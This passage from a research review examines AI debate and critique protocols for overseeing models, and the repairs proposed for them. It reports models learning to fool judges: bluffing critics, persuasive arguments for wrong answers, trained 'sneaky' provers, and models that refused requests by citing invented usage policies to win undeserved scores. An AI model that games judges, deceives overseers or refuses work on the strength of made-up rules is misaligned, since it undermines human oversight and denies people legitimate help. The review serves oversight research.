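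If the Guard has no such advantage, one step succeeds 1% of the time and two steps succeed even less often. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in this case. Adding steps can help only when supervisors already have an advantage.

Nobody has run these chains. The percentages come from measuring single games and multiplying the results, which assumes that the steps are independent. The models were from early 2025 or before, and they were told to deceive, not trained to do so. How success depends on the supervisor's advantage is therefore more informative about current systems than the percentages are.

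### Information or persuasion

A reviewer who reads only the text from the level below, and does no work of her own, can't know more about the answer than that text contains. She can learn more if the new round adds evidence, such as a quotation or a program's output. The new round can also help her see what to check. In the $80 coat example, the problem already contains all the facts, but a reviewer who reads that the 25% rise applies to $60 knows which calculation to do.

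The judge still has to check the arithmetic after another round of critique. If she considers only how clear and relevant the critique sounds, she may again accept the false claim that a 25% rise undoes a 25% cut. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that a reviewer without a separate statement of what a program should do can only check the code against itself, and that a second reviewer from the same model family has no additional information.

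This may explain why extra rounds have had mixed results. Rebuttals changed few verdicts when the judge had already checked the solution or had adopted the critic's opinion. But a rebuttal helped a weak judge whose critic was bluffing, perhaps by prompting the judge to recheck the mathematics. When human jurors discussed a debate they had all read, they became more confident but no more accurate.

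Further rounds of critique can also do harm by making a bad argument more elaborate. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes research in which AI judges' confident errors rose from 1.5% to 7.9% when the wrong answers were elaborately written.

Developers can test an extra round of critique on questions with known answers. They can compare it with a vote among independent answers that takes the same total effort, as Wen and colleagues did, and separately check the cases where every earlier reviewer was wrong. If the extra round rarely corrects those cases, it is mostly choosing among existing opinions and may favor the most persuasive one.

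## Which changes to the protocol help?

The best-supported changes either require objections to include testable evidence or make the judge work out an answer before relying on anyone else's. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, programming and simple facts, where claims are easy to check. Changes to the critic's rewards have had much less testing.

### Objections that carry their own evidence

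*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* defines a valid critique for mathematics that may be too hard for people to mark. A critique consists of a claim *c* that something is wrong and a witness *w*, which is evidence that someone can check using only a small part of the answer. A witness could be a counterexample, a failing test, a wrong line of algebra or two statements that contradict each other. The verifier *V*, a person or a model, has a limited budget *B* for checking it. For a question *q* and an answer *a*, the critique is valid if

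Check_V(*w*; *q*, *a*, *B*) = upheld.

The verifier can also reject the witness or leave the dispute unresolved, but never has to certify the whole answer.

In the $80 coat example, a critic who claims that a 25% rise undoes a 25% cut would have to show the calculation, which would expose the mistake. A critic attacking the wrong answer of $80 can give the correct calculation as a witness.

The definition also excludes many objections that are true but irrelevant. A critic may object that a question is ambiguous only if the ambiguity changes the answer. Google DeepMind's critic quibbled about whether numbers were real or complex, and those objections would not have counted whenever the distinction left the answer unchanged.

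Critics may also claim that an answer is too obscure to check, for example because it doesn't justify a major step. If the verifier agrees, the answer loses. This gives authors a reason to write clearly, but also gives critics an easy complaint, since almost every proof skips something.

To test the rules, the researchers had eight models write 352 questions and answer one another's, which produced 2,464 answers. A panel of models ruled on each critique, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided the cases where the panel disagreed. This took about 90 hours of human work. When a single model replaced the people, even the old and weak GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with their rulings, and the ranking of the eight models hardly changed.

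This suggests that weak judges can rule on narrow claims about work they couldn't do themselves. But nobody had trained the critics to get false claims past these judges. The definition also assumes that the verifier never upholds a false witness. A judge who believes that 91 is prime would still uphold one, so the rule makes her task smaller but doesn't correct her errors.

An answer that survives every critique can also be wrong. Among 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question that no critic had refuted, GPT-5.4 found 160 pairs (4.2%) in which the two answers couldn't both be right. The share was 14% to 18% in pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% in pairs of the strongest models. These figures don't count errors that both answers share, and strong models tend to make the same errors.

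Another rule lets judges reject a critique that makes too many claims at once, so a critic can't win by overwhelming them with weak objections, although no critic in the experiment tried to do this.

Ruling on a single alleged error is easier than ruling on an answer. In Google DeepMind's training runs, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge that spots a flaw in the reasoning may then have to work out the correct answer without help, because a flawed argument can still reach the right number. A judge that rules only on the flaw avoids that work but will reject some correct answers. This is reasonable for a proof, where the reasoning is what matters, but less so for a calculation.

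The rule works best in subjects where a short piece of evidence can expose a mistake. If a report quotes accurately but is misleading overall, a critic may have no single line to point to.

### Sending the dispute to an outside check

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge with an external validator. A generator writes something, such as a short biography or a program, and a critic names one claim about it that is probably false. The validator checks only that claim, using Wikipedia for a biography or running a test for a program. If the claim is false, the critic scores 1 and the generator 0; if it is true, the scores are reversed. The critic therefore earns nothing for objecting to a true claim, however convincing the objection sounds.

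The method rests on a simple piece of mathematics. Let *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*) be 1 if answer *a* to request *s* passes check *c*, and 0 if it fails. The answer passes every check exactly when

min over *c* of *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*) = 1.

A critic that can find a check the answer fails makes the other checks unnecessary.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write eight-sentence biographies. Training with a critic raised the share of its claims that were true from 65.3% to 88.9%, using about 77,000 checks. Checking every claim during training reached 86.7% but took about 439,000 checks. Training with a learned reward model, which scored the text without checking anything, reached 72.3%. The critic-trained model also made slightly more true claims per biography than before, so its accuracy didn't rise just because it said less.

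These figures may be somewhat inflated, because FactScore was both the validator and the measure of the results. If the generator learned to exploit a mistake in FactScore, its score would rise too. On programming, the method also achieved higher average scores than the alternatives while using 9% of their training data.

Wu and colleagues found that a critic that keeps learning works better than a fixed one. This agrees with Google DeepMind's result, but Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from optimising the critic. An external validator may make training the critic safer, because the critic can then improve its score only by finding real errors or flaws in the validator.

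Many of the tasks that debate is meant for have no such validator. If a developer could look up or test every disputed claim, there would be little need for a judge. The method is most useful when each claim is easy to check but there are too many to check them all. It also misses omissions, since a biography that leaves out a fraud conviction can still contain only true statements. The software that certifies quotations in debates about stories is a simpler validator, and it also misses misleading selections of quotations.

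### Making bluffs expensive

The critic in the Qwen training experiment faced no penalty for calling correct solutions wrong. Wells and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* and suggest penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can identify a critique as spurious.

A penalty for spurious objections deters bluffing only if it is large enough. Suppose a critic scores 1 for winning and 0 for conceding, and loses *F* points whenever the judge declares its objection spurious. If its bluffs win 40% of the time and the judge exposes them 30% of the time, bluffing scores 0.4 − 0.3*F* on average, which is worse than conceding when *F* is above about 1.3.

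The judge will sometimes penalise sound objections too. If sound objections win 60% of the time and the judge wrongly calls them spurious 20% of the time, they score 0.6 − 0.2*F* on average, where *F* is the penalty. If *F* is above 3, the critic does better by staying silent. A penalty between 1.3 and 3 would therefore discourage bluffs and still give the critic a reason to report real errors.

Suppose the judge exposes only 13% of the bluffs. The penalty would have to be above 3.1 to discourage them, and the critic would then have no reason to make sound objections either. So the penalty works only if the judge can already recognise many bluffs. The penalty also gives the proposer a reason to call every critique spurious.

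There seems to be no published test of this penalty in debate training. The closest evidence is older and comes from Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, they trained a model to describe the errors in a mathematical proof and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, apart from a check on its format, the reward depended only on how close its score was to an expert's:

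score reward = 1 − |model's score − expert's score|.

A verifier trained this way loses reward if it invents a flaw in a correct proof and lowers the score. But if the proof is bad, the verifier can earn full reward by giving a score of 0 and inventing the reason. Similarly, the critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument correctly concluded that the argument failed but gave the wrong reason.

The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's critiques as well as the proofs. They used the ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the alleged errors exist and justify the score. The new reward was

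reward = format × score reward × critique quality.

Because the reward terms are multiplied together, a critique with a quality of 0 gets no reward even if its score is exactly right. Average critique quality on new examples rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before.

The meta-verifier also supplied those quality figures, so part of the improvement may come from critiques that it scores higher but that aren't better. Experts who marked the best proofs from a model trained on the verifier's scores found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is some outside evidence that the system as a whole worked. That result also depended on a lot of computation when the model was answering, so it doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

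Shao and colleagues later automated the labelling of new proofs. Their system writes several critiques of a proof, then checks each alleged flaw several times. It accepts a critique only if most of the checks confirm it, and labels the proof correct if no flaw is confirmed. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. They also found that models could confirm an alleged flaw more easily than find one, which supports the basic idea of recursive critique.

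Unlike in debate, the verifier is rewarded for accuracy, so it gets no reward for rejecting a correct proof. The method needs expert ratings to get started. Training a debate critic to persuade a judge of the truth has proved slow.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a similar reward for training proof checkers. Another model looks for false objections by comparing the checker's objections with an expert's notes on the same proof. Objections that come after the first fatal error don't count as false. This is fair to a checker that has already found the decisive mistake, but the checker may then be able to add a few invented flaws without losing any reward.

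### Closing at the same time

Wells and colleagues also blame the fact that the critic gets the last word. They suggest that both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can answer the other's. This also seems untested in debate training.

Simultaneous closing statements might not have stopped the Qwen critic from saving its attack for the last turn, because the proposer still wouldn't have seen the objection before writing its own statement. A rule against new objections in closing statements would address this tactic more directly, but someone would have to enforce it.

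Simultaneous statements make it easier to correct for speaking order. When Carro and colleagues tested debates about moral dilemmas in 2025, taking turns gave the second speaker a large advantage. If both sides write at once, researchers can show the judge the same two statements in both orders and average the verdicts. They can't do this when debaters take turns, because the second statement replies to the first and wouldn't make sense if the judge read it first.

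Having both debaters write at the same time doesn't remove the effect of reading order, because the judge still reads one statement first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, human judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where neither side tried to exploit a cognitive bias, the figures were 75% and 32%, although these come from only 72 verdicts. These judges favoured the first speaker, unlike the AI judge in the debates about moral dilemmas. Developers could have two judges read each debate in opposite orders and set aside the cases where they disagree, but this would double the amount of judging and leave some debates without a verdict.

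Wells and colleagues don't know whether such patches can together make the protocol robust, or whether each one will only reveal a subtler problem.

### A judge that answers first

An ordinary judge reads a proposed answer and decides whether it seems right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) instead has the judge write its own answer before using the proposed one, and accept the proposal only if the two match.

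Zhou first showed how an ordinary judge can fail. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and was trained on its own verdicts. Zhou made it answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers it approved from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The wrong answers also fooled other judges. Zhou assembled a panel of three judge models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers in the best of three runs and 65% on average. Using the panel's verdicts as the training reward made matters worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges.

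Requiring the judge to write "My answer:" and commit to a result before giving its verdict cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%. Only telling it to recompute the answer, and to reject the proposed one if unsure, didn't help much, and it still accepted 71.9%. The judge could see the proposed answer in both cases. This comparison used 128 problems, and a Llama judge improved in much the same way.

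The coat example shows why this works. An ordinary judge may read a fluent argument for $80 and find it plausible. A judge who has already written $75 only has to see that 80 and 75 are different numbers, so the quality of the argument no longer matters. A wrong answer gets through only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. If the judge can solve a share *s* of the problems on which the proposed answer is wrong, then

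false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − *s*.

Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so if it worked independently, it should have been wrong on at most about 7%. When instructed to recompute, the judge had an error rate ten times this limit, so it can't have been working independently, even if its written reasoning suggested otherwise. Developers with an answer key can run the same test on other judges.

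The method also worked as a training reward to prevent judge hacking. In this version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the model's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

Committing first helps much less when the judge can't solve the problem. If *s* is 30%, the upper limit on false acceptances is 70%. The actual rate may be far lower when there are many possible wrong answers, because the judge and the proposer will often make different mistakes, but on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers always match. A judge who solves only 30% of problems would also reject about 70% of correct answers, because she accepts only answers she has found herself.

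Programs are harder still to compare, because two correct programs can look completely different. Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each problem, and measured how far their approval rate exceeded the share of chosen programs that passed the tests. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Perhaps a weak judge that finds its own mistake in someone else's program takes the match as confirmation that the program is correct.

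The mathematics result is therefore less relevant to supervising stronger models than it first appears. Zhou's judge was much better at the problems than the model it judged, because that model had to answer with little reasoning. Debate is meant for cases where the judge is weaker than the model. A judge who accepts only answers she could have found alone gets no benefit from a stronger model's abilities.

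The method might be more useful for the small claim on which a debate ends, since the judge is supposed to be able to settle that claim herself, but Zhou didn't test the method in debates. The matching rule would also have to be strict, because a judge who commits to an answer may abandon it when challenged, as Kim and Khashabi's models often did.

### Stronger judges and trained judges

A judge can also reason at length before deciding. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested whether this makes the judge harder to exploit. The researchers trained Qwen3 models as judges to predict the scores, from 0 to 9, that the larger gpt-oss-120b gave to answers to a wide range of requests. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers then used the judges' scores to train other models, and had gpt-oss-120b grade those models' answers.

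The judges that didn't reason failed in the familiar way, with the scores they gave rising throughout training while gpt-oss-120b's fell. With judges that reasoned, gpt-oss-120b's scores also rose, because of the adversarial outputs mentioned earlier.

The models had learned to refuse requests by claiming that a request broke the usage policy, inventing a policy to fit it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. One of them, based on the small Llama 3.1 8B, beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, even though the judge's instructions already included a rule meant to prevent outputs designed to win undeserved scores.

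Reasoning therefore protected the judges from simple exploitation but left them open to a more elaborate trick. It also took a lot of computing power. The judge and the model being trained each used 32 processors, and a full run took about 120 hours. The judges also had to learn from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. Giving non-reasoning judges a list of criteria from gpt-oss-120b did not have the same effect.

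These experiments had no critic. An opponent could have objected that the policy didn't exist, and a judge with a copy of the real policy could have checked.

Another option is to train the judge on attempts to fool it. In an early example, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, while a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that would fool it. The researchers repeated the process, so the verifier kept learning from new attempts to deceive it.

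The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so the method also produced a model that was better at misleading people. The method needs an answer key, so using it on tasks without one depends on the verifier's skill carrying over to them.

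Wells and colleagues suggest that developers could instead use the most capable model available as the judge and adjust it to match a set of human verdicts. They think developers could rely on such a judge only for tasks where people can settle a debate's final claims, because otherwise nobody could check its verdicts.

### The repairs compared

The table includes several repairs from earlier sections. One is the audit that follows from the work of Elasky and colleagues. It tests beforehand whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge does and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

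| Repair | Unsound rebuttals it addresses | Evidence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable objections | False or irrelevant objections | Weak judges mostly agreed with people on mathematics, but nobody had trained the critics to fool them | Works only where short evidence can expose an error |
| External validator | Invented facts and false objections | More accurate biographies and better programs | Needs a reliable source or test, and misses omissions |
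| Verified quotations | Invented quotations | Part of the successful debates about stories | Genuine quotations can still mislead |
| Penalty for spurious critiques | Bluffs | Apparently untested in debate training; a related reward improved critiques of proofs | Needs a judge who recognises bluffs, and can silence sound objections |
| Simultaneous closing statements | Attacks tailored to the other side's last reply | Apparently untested in debate training | A new objection can still go unanswered |
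| Word limits | Long, aggressive critiques | Stopped the critic from dominating debates about mathematics | Leave little room to explain subtle errors |
| Cross-examination | Terms that change meaning | Mainly theoretical | Doesn't locate a hidden error |
| Prover-estimator debate | Obfuscated arguments | Proof for stable arguments; small models learned little | Can reject sound arguments that depend on every step |
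| Judge answers first | Plausible arguments for wrong answers | False acceptances fell from 71.9% to 1.2% on school mathematics | The judge must be able to solve the problem |
| Judge that reasons | Simple attempts to please the judge | Resisted these but rewarded invented policies | As many processors as the model in training |
| Judge trained on deceptive solutions | Tricks like those in its training | Harder to fool on school mathematics | Needs an answer key, and also trains a deceiver |
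| Jury | Mistakes that only one judge makes | Small gain with people; a strict AI panel accepted 55% to 65% of wrong answers | More judging, and no protection against shared errors |
| Audit of critic and judge | Errors from critics that are no better than the judge | Fits the results for five pairs of models | Needs a sample with known answers |
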